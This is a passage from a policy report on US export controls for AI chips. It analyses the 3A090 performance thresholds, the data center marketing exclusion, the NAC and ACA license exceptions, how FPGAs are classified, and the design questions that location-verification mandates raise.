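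TPP alone does not show how much performance buyers lost, because performance also depends on memory speed. At its dense 16-bit rate, the H20 can perform about 37 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with about 295 for the H100. The H20 is therefore much better suited to work that needs little arithmetic per byte than to work that needs a lot. Generating text with a large language model often needs little, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each new piece of text. Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running large language models, which is close to its advantage in memory speed.

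NVIDIA adapted existing dies in a hurry, so a designer with more time might do better. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) explored many possible chip designs that would comply with the rules and estimated how fast each would run the two stages of a language model's work. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decoding, it produces the answer piece by piece. Compared with an existing restricted chip, their best designs were 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decoding.

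The small gain in prefill suggests that the limits on arithmetic are hard to design around, while the larger gain in decoding shows that the definition leaves designers more room to improve speed there. Ning and Wentzlaff also found that TPP alone is a loose guide to a chip's performance. When they combined it with limits on the chip's architecture, the range of performance among chips that met the same criteria became up to 42.4 times narrower. BIS could therefore write a definition that fits its purpose more closely, but it would have to measure more features of each chip.

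### Whether the definition covered the chips that mattered

SemiAnalysis saw the three chips as proof that the controls had failed again. Its analysts had believed that BIS had closed every loophole they could imagine, but NVIDIA had compliant samples within weeks. This is predictable when a definition consists of published numbers, because the vendor knows exactly where the limits are, knows its own chips better than BIS does, and has billions of dollars of sales at stake.

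Aarne and Petrie (2025) judged the October 2023 thresholds more favorably in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their paper is part of a series on flexHEGs, proposed security processors that would let an AI chip prove how someone is using it. Any agreement to install these processors would need to define which chips require them, so they looked at whether 3A090 shows that such a definition can be written. They concluded that the October 2023 version, though imperfect, seems to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. They offered the American thresholds as a working example and a starting point, without proposing to adopt them unchanged.

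The smuggling is better evidence for their view than it may seem. A Chinese company could legally buy an H20 from a distributor, so if it risked buying a smuggled H100 instead, the H20 was not an adequate substitute for its purposes. Companies had less reason to take that risk in early 2023, when they could buy the H800, which had the H100's processing speed.

Smuggling did not fully replace legal circumvention, since Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 to comply with the rules. BIS's own reasoning suggests that the H20 matters. With a TPP 1.4 percent higher, it would have been a 3A090.b chip, the kind that BIS said a well-funded developer could use to train large AI systems. No technical property changes at a TPP of 2,400 that would make the H20 harmless and a slightly faster chip dangerous. In 2025 the government imposed a separate license requirement on the H20.

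Much of the disagreement is about which chips count as relevant. BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds mainly to control chips for training AI, and for training they worked fairly well. The arithmetic performance of the best legal chip fell by more than four-fifths, and buyers turned to smuggled chips. The thresholds worked badly for running finished models, since the H20 could outperform the H100 at that task. Designers made chips that fell below both the 2022 and 2023 thresholds, but only the 2023 thresholds forced them to give up most of the performance a developer needs for training.

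Of the two kinds of evasion, location verification addresses smuggling. The smuggled chips that Aarne and Petrie had in mind fall within 3A090, and if those chips had carried the feature, their sellers might have learned where they went. When a chip below the thresholds is sold openly to a Chinese buyer, there is no diversion to detect. But if the government later restricts that chip by other means, as it did with the H20, someone may have a reason to smuggle it. A mandate that refers only to the 3A090 thresholds would not have required NVIDIA to build location verification into the chip.

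Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the right threshold depends on what the law requires of the chip's owner or maker. They would set a low threshold for a simple duty to register data center chips, because a registry costs little to run and makes it easier to extend oversight later. By the same logic, a feature that is expensive to build would call for a higher threshold than a cheap one. BIS chose the numbers in 3A090 to decide which exports need a license, and there is no reason to assume they are also right for a security feature.

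They expect any such threshold to need regular renegotiation as technology changes. BIS likewise told companies in 2023 that it would keep its control parameters under review, but its performance thresholds have stayed the same for three years while chips have become much faster. The TPP threshold of 4,800 was about 30 percent of the H100's TPP when BIS published the rule. It is less than 9 percent of the B300's, which is about 56,000 by Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures. As the fastest chips get faster, more of the products above the fixed threshold are ones that a smuggler would have little reason to choose, but their vendors would still have to comply with any mandate that uses that threshold.

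## The data center marketing test and the Notified Advanced Computing exception

If 3A090 depended only on TPP and performance density, it would cover ordinary gaming cards. NVIDIA's RTX 4070, which launched at $599 in 2023, has a TPP of about 1,864 and a die of about 295 square millimeters. Its density of 6.3 would put it in 3A090.a, the same tier as the H100. AMD's RX 9070 XT, a $599 gaming card from 2025, would also fall in 3A090.a, with a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of 8.7.

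Note 2 to the entry excludes both cards. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, 3A090.a and 3A090.b do not apply to an item that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. The natural reading is that the item must be neither designed nor marketed for data centers. A vendor therefore cannot exclude a server chip by advertising it to gamers, and a gaming chip loses the exclusion if its vendor also markets it for data centers. How buyers use the chip is not part of the test.

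Note 2 does not remove chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more from the entry. However, a chip at that level that is not designed or marketed for data centers can qualify for two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). A license exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a license if the shipment meets certain conditions.

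### Which chips qualify and when BIS needs notice

For a processor that is subject to the EAR, the entry and BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* together give this decision tree:

1. **TPP below 1,600:** the chip is outside 3A090, whatever its market.
2. **TPP of 1,600 or more, not a data center product:**
   - Below 4,800, the chip is outside 3A090 under Note 2.
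   - At 4,800 or more, it belongs to 3A090.a but can qualify for NAC or ACA.
3. **TPP of 1,600 or more, a data center product:**
   - If it meets neither tier's thresholds, it is outside 3A090.
   - If it meets only those of 3A090.b, it can qualify for NAC or ACA.
   - If it meets those of 3A090.a, it cannot use either exception.
4. **For a chip that can qualify, the destination and the buyer determine the exception:**
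   - NAC applies to exports to Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, wherever they operate. The exporter must notify BIS first.
   - ACA applies to other buyers in two further groups of countries, which the United States lists for national security or missile technology concerns. It also applies to transfers within Macau or an embargoed country. It requires no notice.

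NAC originally served both purposes. BIS split it into two exceptions in April 2024, and *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, a notice to exporters, explains the difference. The headquarters rule matters for companies with foreign subsidiaries. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated May 31, 2026, that the underlying license requirement applies to Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by taking delivery at an office in another country.

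Both exceptions require a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. Stricter controls elsewhere in the regulations generally override them, so an exporter cannot use NAC to supply a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of buyers that face special restrictions.

An exporter must file a NAC notice at least 25 calendar days before shipping. The notice gives the chip's TPP and performance density and includes a datasheet or other document showing how the vendor designed and marketed the chip. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), BIS also asks for the parties, quantity, value and expected end use. An exporter who doesn't know the density can authorize BIS to ask the chip's designer.

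BIS has 25 days from registration to tell the exporter that it needs a license. If BIS has not made contact, its tracking system issues either a confirmation number on the 25th day or an instruction to apply for a license, so the exporter cannot just wait 25 days and ship. The 25-day count stops during a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe or a system failure of several days.

Meeting the technical criteria does not guarantee clearance. BIS reviews each notice for national security concerns and may require a license application because of the quantity or the buyer. For the same reason, it declined to publish a list of eligible chips.

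The procedure suits a sale to one known customer much better than a consumer launch. Each notice can name only one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party to it. Repeat shipments to that user need no new notice if they stay within the stated quantity and value, but only the exporter that filed can use the clearance. A company that wants to sell gaming cards through thousands of Chinese shops would find this nearly unworkable, which probably explains why NVIDIA redesigned its best gaming card for China instead of relying on NAC.

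### The exceptions after November 2026

NAC and ACA appear to have survived the November 2026 rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the license exceptions that BIS removed were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, after it had created NAC and ACA. The investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) names two of the removed exceptions, and neither is NAC or ACA. The November 2026 rule also restored the license requirements for the country groups that NAC and ACA serve.

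ACA's 2024 text applies only to destinations in the older groups, which do not include the five countries that BIS added. If BIS kept that wording, a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800 could go to a local buyer in one of the older groups under ACA but would need a license to go to a local buyer in Singapore, one of the five. Note 2 does not create this difference, because a chip outside 3A090 is outside it for every destination.

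### What counts as evidence of design or marketing

The entry lists no related definitions, and § 740.8 calls for documents without explaining how BIS weighs them. In the FAQ, BIS asks exporters to show whether a chip is for "datacenter or consumer use", but workstation cards for engineers and film studios don't clearly fit either category. Under Note 2 itself, however, a vendor only has to show that the card is not a data center product.

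In practice, several features distinguish the two kinds of product, but vendors, resellers and buyers can change most of them.

| Evidence | Suggests a data center product | Suggests another product | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet and advertising | Servers, clusters, AI training | Games, displays, design software | The vendor writes both |
| Driver license | Allows use in data centers | Forbids it | Contract terms do not stop the card from working |
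| Cooling | No fans, relies on the server's airflow | Its own fans | A workshop can replace the cooler |
| Form factor | Slim enough to pack into a server | Three or more slots wide | A workshop can move the chip to another board |
| Memory | Large capacity, often high-bandwidth memory | Smaller capacity, graphics memory | Some data center cards also use graphics memory |
| Sales channel | Server makers and cloud companies | Shops and PC makers | Resellers can redirect the cards |

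In late 2017 NVIDIA barred data center deployment in the license for its GeForce gaming card drivers, except for blockchain processing. It had a commercial reason, since customers who put cheap gaming cards in servers do not buy its more expensive data center products. NVIDIA did not write the clause to satisfy BIS, because 3A090 came years later. The clause is still good evidence of the market NVIDIA intends for the cards, but it is weak evidence of where they end up.

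"Designed" could also refer to either the silicon or the finished card. If BIS looked only at the silicon, Note 2 would exclude much less, because NVIDIA often uses one die in both gaming and data center products. The government's conduct in 2023 suggests that it looks at the finished card. That October, NVIDIA told investors that the government had moved up the effective date of the license requirement for data center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. NVIDIA listed the L40S, a data center card, as affected, but not the RTX 4090, a gaming card with the same die and a TPP above 4,800.

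The wording also leaves open whose marketing counts. A server maker might advertise a machine full of gaming cards while the cards' vendor markets them only for gaming. Note 2 does not specify whether that advertisement makes the cards data center products, so a vendor that wants to keep the exclusion has good reason to monitor its resellers.

BIS also sees this evidence mainly for the faster chips, because exporters using NAC have to submit it. The vendor of a chip below 4,800 can apply Note 2 itself, classifying the chip from evidence it largely created, and ship without telling BIS unless another control applies.

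### The RTX 4090 and RTX 4090D

The RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's fastest gaming card when the 2023 thresholds took effect. NVIDIA's specifications list a dense 8-bit rate of 660.6 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8, or 5,285, about 10 percent above the limit in Note 2. The card falls under 3A090.a, so an exporter could send it to China only with a license or under NAC.

In December 2023 NVIDIA announced the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. It has 14,592 general-purpose cores, compared with 16,384 in the RTX 4090, and NVIDIA reduced the matrix circuits in the same proportion. The maximum clock speed did not change, so the TPP is 5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384, or about 4,707. That is roughly 2 percent below the 4,800 threshold. NVIDIA said the card was about 5 percent slower in games.

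A user could push the card past 4,800 by raising its clock speed 2 percent. This would not change its classification, which depends on the rate NVIDIA claims.

NVIDIA has used the AD102 die in products with four different legal outcomes. The table uses a die area of 609 square millimeters.

| Card | Market | TPP | Density | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | Data centers | 1,912 | 3.1 | Outside, by the thresholds |
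| L40S | Data centers | 5,864 | 9.6 | 3A090.a, no NAC or ACA |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, can use NAC or ACA |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | Outside, by Note 2 |

Both the L20 and the RTX 4090D are outside the entry, but the gaming card has almost two and a half times the TPP of the L20 and about twice that of the H20. If NVIDIA sold the RTX 4090D for data centers, the card would move into 3A090.a without any change to the chip.

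However, TPP overstates how useful these gaming cards are for AI. Training software often multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits for accuracy. The RTX 4090 does this at half its normal 16-bit rate, or about 165 teraflops, while the L40S reaches about 362. The TPP formula doesn't account for the format of the running total, so the two cards' TPP scores are much closer than their speeds for this work.

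NVIDIA did the same with the next generation in January 2025. It lists the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, which gives a dense rate of 1,676 and a TPP of 6,704. It lists the Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, at 2,375, which gives a TPP of 4,750. This time NVIDIA kept the number of general-purpose cores and cut the AI rate by 29 percent. Gamers lost little, because the cut fell mainly on the arithmetic that BIS counts. A later version, the RTX 5090D V2, also has less memory and memory bandwidth, neither of which affects TPP.

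### Gaming and workstation cards in data centers

Some buyers put gaming cards in data centers. Cloud companies such as RunPod rent out RTX 4090s by the hour. In November 2023 Wccftech reported that factories in China were taking apart thousands of RTX 4090s and rebuilding them as AI cards, with slimmer coolers that let several fit in one server. After the cards were sold, the factories changed the two most visible signs of a gaming product, its size and its fans.

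These reports show that the conversion is practical, but not how much of China's AI computing power comes from converted cards. Sales figures would not show this either, because they record who first bought the cards, not how they were eventually used.

Workstation cards are even closer to data center products. NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in a Workstation Edition with fans and a Server Edition that relies on the server's airflow. Both use the same GPU design, have 96 gigabytes of memory, and have a TPP far above 4,800. Only the Workstation Edition could plausibly qualify for NAC, although a buyer could put it in a server with enough space and cooling.

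A gaming card's main handicap is in large clusters. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each but needs at least six RTX 4090s with 24 gigabytes each. The H100s can exchange 900 gigabytes per second over NVIDIA's dedicated link, while the RTX 4090 lacks that link and exchanges about 64 gigabytes per second through an ordinary expansion slot. The smaller memory and slower connection don't matter much for a small model that fits on one card.

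### Whether the test draws the line in the right place

BIS presented its 2023 changes as an attempt to make the controls more focused, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary of the rule for traders, describes the consumer exemption as part of that effort. Without Note 2, a shop exporting a $599 graphics card could need the same kind of license as a company exporting an H100. A governance mandate with the same exclusion would also spare millions of gamers a location feature on their home computers. The feature would add little security on most of those cards, because few buyers want to train a large model on them.

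The argument is weaker near the top of the range. A buyer who needs to run many copies of a small model has little use for fast links between chips, and an RTX 4090D or 5090D offers a lot of computing power for the price. Note 2 excludes these cards even when a buyer openly plans to install thousands of them in a data center, because the exclusion depends on how the vendor designed and marketed them. Other controls on buyers and end uses may still apply.

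BIS's November 2026 control applies to data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, along with related products and software. The RTX 4090D is in neither group, so an exporter could supply about 2,550 of them, enough to exceed the threshold, without needing a license under that rule.

BIS could address this with a test based on actual use, but a chip's classification would then change from buyer to buyer. That classification would come too late for a feature that must be built into the chip, because the vendor has to decide whether to include it before knowing where each card will end up. A lower TPP ceiling in Note 2 would be easier to apply, but it would also cover more cards used only for gaming.

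### The difference for a governance mandate

A chip that Note 2 excludes is not in 3A090, but a chip shipped under NAC or ACA is. If Congress required location verification on every chip in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, NVIDIA would have to add it to the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but not to the RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D. The versions designed for China would be exempt, as with the A800 and H800.

Such a mandate could also affect gamers in the United States. An RTX 5090 sold by a shop in Ohio is still a 3A090.a chip, even though the domestic sale needs no export license. The shop's customers would get a location feature if the bill covers all sales, but not if it covers only exports. Congress could avoid this by writing its own exclusion for such products, as the AI OVERWATCH Act does.

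A bill that applied only to exports *requiring a license*, by contrast, would not cover a workstation card that qualified for NAC, even if the card were going to a buyer in China. This would waste the information in the NAC notice, which already names the end user and the expected use. Location verification would let BIS check whether the card had stayed where the exporter said it would go.

Note 4 extends the Note 2 exclusion to products built around an excluded chip, so a gaming computer is not covered merely because it contains an RTX 4090D. NAC has no equivalent exclusion, so a computer containing an RTX 4090 can fall under one of the related entries, and its exporter then has to meet the exception's conditions for the whole machine.

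The marketing test favors companies with separate consumer and data center lines. NVIDIA and AMD can give each product its own name, cooler and datasheet, and keep the gaming versions outside the entry. If a startup's only product is an accelerator with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 6, the chip is outside 3A090 as long as the startup sells it only to workstation users. Once the startup advertises it to a cloud company, the chip becomes a 3A090.a product, and the startup would have to add location verification to it.

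## How the definition treats FPGAs and other reconfigurable chips

The data center marketing test depends on a vendor knowing what its chip is for, and the maker of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) often doesn't know. An FPGA leaves the factory without a fixed function, and the customer configures its circuits by loading a file. The same FPGA model may filter radar signals for one buyer and run a neural network for another, and either buyer can load a new file in seconds.

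FPGAs can fall under 3A090. In Note 3 to the entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists "field-programmable logic devices", its term for FPGAs and similar chips, and "adaptive processors" alongside GPUs and chips built for a single application. To be a 3A090 item, an FPGA must still meet the TPP and density thresholds, and the Note 2 exclusion applies to it as to any other chip.

BIS does not define "adaptive processor". It probably meant chips like AMD's Versal family, which combines an FPGA with other processors. AMD (2022) presented Versal as the industry's first adaptive compute acceleration platform (ACAP).

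### How an FPGA computes

Most of an FPGA is configurable logic built from lookup tables. Each table is a tiny memory that stores the output for every combination of a few input bits. A table with six inputs holds 64 outputs, so it can implement any logic circuit with six inputs and one output. Configurable wiring joins hundreds of thousands of these tables into larger circuits, including multipliers. This design is flexible but wasteful, since even an 8-bit multiplier takes dozens of tables.

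Vendors therefore also build multipliers directly into the silicon. Customers choose how to connect these hardened blocks and which of several number formats the blocks use, but they cannot alter the multipliers themselves. Altera's *FPGA Coprocessing Evolution*, an older white paper, explains that a customer also needs arithmetic cores, a compiler that arranges them, and libraries of functions before an FPGA can act as a coprocessor.

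Some products also include AI engines, an array of small processors with their own memory and instructions. According to AMD's slides, Versal has such an array beside its programmable logic to provide more computing per unit of silicon. AI engines run software, much as a GPU does, and a customer can leave them idle but cannot add more.

### What BIS says about user configuration

Companies raised the difficulty soon after the October 2022 rule. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that programmable chips have "no inherent communications or calculations capability" and asked for a practical manual, or for measures borrowed from older entries on programmable devices. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency considered writing a guide with its technical advisory committee but decided to simplify the calculation instead. The resulting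 measure, TPP, is clearer than the 2022 one, but it doesn't settle which configuration an exporter should assume.

The closest guidance on FPGAs is in the technical notes, which rate every chip at the theoretical peak its manufacturer claims. This suggests that an exporter should rate an FPGA in its fastest configuration, whatever the customer plans to load. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never mentions user configuration in the entry and does not define "processing unit". BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (January 2023) does not cover FPGAs, and BIS's December 2023 answers about the new parameters deal only with die area. The changes Morrison Foerster lists from November 2026 do not address programmable chips either.

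On user configuration, then, BIS is silent. Three questions follow from that.

TPP adds up all processing units on a chip, which raises the question of whether configurable logic counts, since a customer can build extra multipliers out of lookup tables. If an 8-bit multiply-accumulate circuit takes 100 tables and runs at 500 megahertz, filling all of the roughly 900,000 tables in AMD's Versal VC1902 would give 9,000 circuits. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, they would perform 9 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 72. The chip's AI engines alone have a TPP of 1,065. Counting the logic would rarely change a classification, but it would make the calculation depend on how efficiently someone could fit circuits onto the chip.

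The TPP of Altera's Stratix 10 NX depends on how BIS counts bit length in a format called Block FP16, in which a group of 8-bit numbers shares one exponent. The chip performs 143 trillion operations per second in this format, the same rate as on 8-bit integers. If BIS counts the inputs as 8 bits long, the TPP is 1,144. If it counts 16, as the format's name suggests, the TPP is 2,288, well above the lowest threshold in 3A090. The technical notes do not explain how to treat a shared exponent, but counting 8 bits seems more sensible because the chip multiplies 8-bit numbers.

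BIS calculates TPP using a hardened block's theoretical maximum clock speed, but a customer's design often runs more slowly because signals must cross the configurable wiring. A design that runs at half the rated speed performs half the arithmetic that the TPP indicates. GPUs also fall short of their peak rates, but their clock speed doesn't depend on how well a customer laid out the circuits.

Engineers compare reconfigurable chips with ordinary processors. *Comparative Analysis of Present and Future Space Processors with Device Metrics* (2024) applies measures from a research center at the University of Florida to central processors, signal processors, FPGAs, GPUs and hybrids. It recommends using the measures for a first comparison, then studying the best candidates in more depth. An export classification has no such second stage, so the first estimate decides the legal result.

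### TPP of four devices

The table covers chips from three American vendors: AMD, which bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022; Altera, in which Intel sold a majority stake in 2025; and Achronix, a much smaller company. Its results are calculated from the vendors' published figures for the number of hardened units on each chip, the operations each unit can perform per clock cycle, and the highest rated clock speed. The vendors did not supply these classifications themselves.

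| Device | Hardened arithmetic | Format with the highest TPP | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Above 1,600? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Versal VC1902 | 400 AI engines | 8 × 8 bits | 133 | about 1,065 | No |
| AMD Versal VC2802 | 304 newer AI engines | 8 × 4 bits | 405 | about 3,240 | Yes |
| Altera Agilex 7 AGM 039 | 12,300 multiplier blocks | 18 × 19 bits | 44 | about 840 | No |
| Achronix Speedster7t AC7t1500 | 2,560 machine learning blocks | 8 × 8 bits | 61 | about 490 | No |

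The AMD figures exclude the chips' ordinary multiplier blocks, which would add roughly 80 to 120 to the TPP but wouldn't change either result.

Only the VC2802 exceeds 1,600, and its score depends heavily on how the formula treats inputs of different lengths. Its AI engines can multiply 8-bit numbers by 4-bit numbers twice as fast as they multiply two 8-bit numbers. BIS uses the length of the longer input, so the faster operation still counts as 8-bit and the TPP doubles. Without that mode, the AI engines would score about 1,620, barely above the threshold.

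At a TPP of 3,240, the VC2802 would need more than 2,000 square millimeters of logic, about two and a half times the area of the H100's die, for its performance density to be low enough to fall outside 3A090. The entry therefore almost certainly covers a VC2802 sold for data centers. The chip is in the higher tier if its logic area is 547 square millimeters or less, and in the lower tier if the area is larger. An FPGA's configurable wiring and on-chip memory count toward this area, and BIS confirmed in its December 2023 answers that exporters must include memory on a logic die. As a result, FPGAs tend to have a low performance density for their manufacturing process, which helps them stay outside 3A090.

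Whether 3A090 covers a chip depends on the chip's market as well as its calculated performance. AMD sells the VE2802, which has the same number of AI engines as the VC2802, in a product line for cars, robots and other equipment outside data centers. Under Note 2, the VE2802 is outside 3A090 as long as AMD keeps it out of the data center market. Excluding the VC2802 is much harder to defend because AMD has promoted its product line for data center computing, among other uses.

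### The older control on FPGAs

BIS controlled FPGAs long before it wrote 3A090. Entry 3A001.a.7 covers a field-programmable logic device that has either:

- more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, or
- a combined one-way serial data rate of 500 gigabits per second or more.

The data rate is the peak rate of one transceiver (a circuit that sends and receives data) multiplied by the number of transceivers. Achronix's Speedster7t has 32 transceivers that run at up to 112 gigabits per second each, for a total of 3,584 gigabits per second. That is more than seven times the limit in 3A001.a.7, although the chip's TPP is less than a third of the lowest threshold in 3A090. All four devices in the table exceed the limit in 3A001.a.7, the older of the two rules.

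Both criteria in 3A001.a.7 measure how much data can enter and leave the chip, rather than how much arithmetic it can do. Data flow matters in radar, signals intelligence and communications equipment. The criteria are also easier to apply than a measure of arithmetic, because transceivers and pins are physical parts that no configuration file can add. The entry has no data center test, so an FPGA for a radio mast and one for a server receive the same classification. Its limits come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, so other member states control the same chips. By contrast, BIS wrote 3A090 on its own.

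The commenter who asked for older measures was thinking of entries like this one. Adopting its limits in a governance mandate would be a mistake, because they would cover a large share of high-end FPGAs on the basis of communications capacity, including many with too little arithmetic capacity to be useful in an AI cluster.

An FPGA can fit 3A001 and also reach the 3A090 performance levels. BIS classifies such a chip under 3A001.z, and the license requirements of both entries apply. Other FPGAs are classified by their encryption functions. In the Altera forum thread *FPGA A5ED013AB23AE2V Security Category*, a customer asked about the export status of an Agilex 5 FPGA, and an Altera employee replied that the company's database lists it under 5A002, an encryption entry. That entry has its own .z paragraph for products that reach the 3A090 levels. A mandate that refers only to chips "classified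 under 3A090" could therefore miss an FPGA that reaches those levels but is classified under another entry. Referring to the performance levels, or adding the .z paragraphs, would close this gap.

### What a vendor could fix in hardware

A vendor can build in a security feature only if the customer's configuration cannot remove it. High-end FPGAs already contain a suitable place for one, a fixed controller that loads the configuration when the chip starts. The controller can serve as a root of trust because it starts with code and keys that nobody can change after manufacture and uses them to check the digital signature on whatever it loads next.

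Today, configuration signing on FPGAs protects the customer. A defense contractor can permanently store a fingerprint of its own signing key in the chip, which then rejects any configuration the contractor has not signed, so someone who captures the equipment cannot easily load a different design. To meet a governance mandate, the vendor would need a function that the customer's key cannot switch off, which differs from the arrangement these buyers chose.

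For location verification, the vendor could store a secret key in the fixed controller, where the circuits that customers program cannot read it. The controller would use the key to sign its reply to each timed message.

On many boards the message would have to pass through circuits that the customer configured, or through a host computer. The customer could block or delay it there, which would make the check fail or make the chip appear farther away than it is. The customer could not easily fake a nearby location, because that would require making the reply arrive sooner or producing a valid signature without the key. The vendor or BIS would still have to decide what a failed check means, because an FPGA in a sealed industrial network would fail too.

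An FPGA offers a convenient point of enforcement. Most high-end models lose their configuration when the power goes off, so the controller could load a new one only if there had been a recent location check. This would work in a data center, but not for a ship's radar or a radio mast that must restart after a storm while its network link is down.

The vendor could instead require its own signature on every configuration, and decline to sign those that turn the chip into an AI accelerator. This would be much more intrusive, because engineers may produce many versions of a design in a day and the configuration file often contains their most valuable work. A design for multiplying matrices may serve radar or wireless signals as well as AI, so inspecting the file might not show whether the design is meant for AI.

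The controller can also be broken. In 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar published Starbleed, an attack that defeated the encryption and authentication of configuration files on an older family of Xilinx chips. The flaw was in the silicon, so Xilinx could not fix it with an update. Newer chips use different designs, but attackers have a long time to find another flaw in a chip that stays in service for fifteen years.

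### Three ways to define coverage

Congress or BIS could define covered FPGAs by the peak performance of their hardened arithmetic blocks, by the configuration loaded onto them, or by the board they are sold on.

| Basis for coverage | Who would have to comply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak hardened arithmetic | The chip's vendor | The vendor knows the figure before production | Covers the chip even when it does no AI work |
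| Configuration loaded | Mostly the customer | Follows actual use | Can change at any time after sale |
| Board sold as an accelerator | The board's seller | Leaves most industrial uses alone | Buyers can put bare chips on their own boards |

Under the first approach, a vendor would add up the AI engines and multiplier blocks at their highest rated speed and ignore the lookup tables. Of the four devices above, this would cover only the VC2802. It could miss unusual designs, such as neural networks that use 1-bit numbers, which configurable logic handles well. But the vendor would know whether a chip was covered while it could still change the hardware, and a customer could not change that result later.

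Coverage by configuration doesn't suit a hardware duty, even though it looks more precise. A telecoms company could buy an exempt chip, load an AI design a year later and then own a covered chip that lacks the required feature. To prevent this, the vendor would have to build the feature into every chip with enough hardened arithmetic, which would repeat the first approach and add monitoring. A rule about configurations makes more sense as a condition on the buyer than as a specification for the chip.

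A board test would be easy to apply in clear cases such as AMD's Alveo V70, announced in 2023 as a card for AI inference in data centers, and the accelerator card that Achronix sells with its Speedster7t chip. The test would cover Achronix's card, which has a TPP of about 490, only if it replaced the TPP threshold rather than supplementing it. Other companies also design boards around FPGAs, and for those boards the duty would fall on a company that cannot change the chip's security controller. Congress would therefore have to require the chip's vendor to supply a suitable version.

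Combining peak hardened arithmetic with the existing data center test seems the best of these options. It is close to what 3A090 already does, and BIS could remove most of the uncertainty with a short technical note on configurable logic, shared exponents and clock speed. It would still miss a buyer who takes exempt chips from an industrial supplier and installs them in a data center. But these chips have TPPs of 500 to 1,100, so the buyer would need roughly 15 to 32 of them to match the peak arithmetic of one H100, and high-end FPGAs are expensive.

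### The cost to telecoms and defense

BIS wrote in 2023 that it had not meant the 2022 controls to cover telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it, and that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer. That position helps the makers of finished equipment more than the makers of FPGAs. A general-purpose FPGA is not designed for telecommunications alone, even if most of its buyers build base stations, so whether it is exempt depends on the thresholds and on Note 2.

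How "data center" is defined matters here because phone companies run some network functions on servers. In *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed defining a data center as a facility that gives "shared access to applications and data" through complex networking, computing and storage. It wanted to separate such sites from equipment at the edge of a network. This wording would probably exclude a radio mast, but a phone company's switching center might fit it.

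The association also opposed governance features on chips in general. It argued that they would add design costs and that foreign buyers worried about privacy or American surveillance would avoid chips with them. It did not estimate the design costs or the lost sales, and it represents the companies that would bear both. The concern about lost sales is still plausible for FPGAs, because many go into communications networks and weapons, whose owners have good reason to object to a function they cannot inspect or switch off.

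Sales volume would determine much of the cost per chip. If a location feature costs $20 million to design and test, it adds $20 per chip across a million chips but $1,000 per chip across 20,000. FPGA vendors sell many models, some of them in small numbers to aerospace and defense customers. Those customers often keep buying the same part for a decade or more, and they may have to requalify their equipment when a chip's design changes.

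Replacing a chip is costly for them as well. The association noted that manufacturers integrate chips so tightly into finished products that they rarely arrange a second supplier. This protects the vendor's existing sales, since a customer cannot easily redesign a radar to avoid a location feature. The greater commercial risk comes with the next generation of equipment, when a European or Asian manufacturer chooses an FPGA again and can consider where the chip comes from.

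## The 2025 presumption that an advanced chip is covered

An FPGA's TPP can be uncertain even when its vendor reports every figure honestly, and some vendors have a reason to report false figures. A vendor normally classifies its own chip, and the foundry that manufactures it relies on the vendor to say how fast the finished product will be.

In late 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die that TSMC, the largest foundry, had made in Taiwan. Since 2020, American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a license. TSMC matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS later reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had obtained them all.

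The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on foundries and packaging companies in January 2025. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the danger of designers misstating a chip's classification "is not hypothetical". It cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries but did not mention Huawei's die.

### Why a warning sign was not enough

BIS had tried a milder remedy in 2023. It told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer claimed about its speed. The foundry then had to investigate before shipping.

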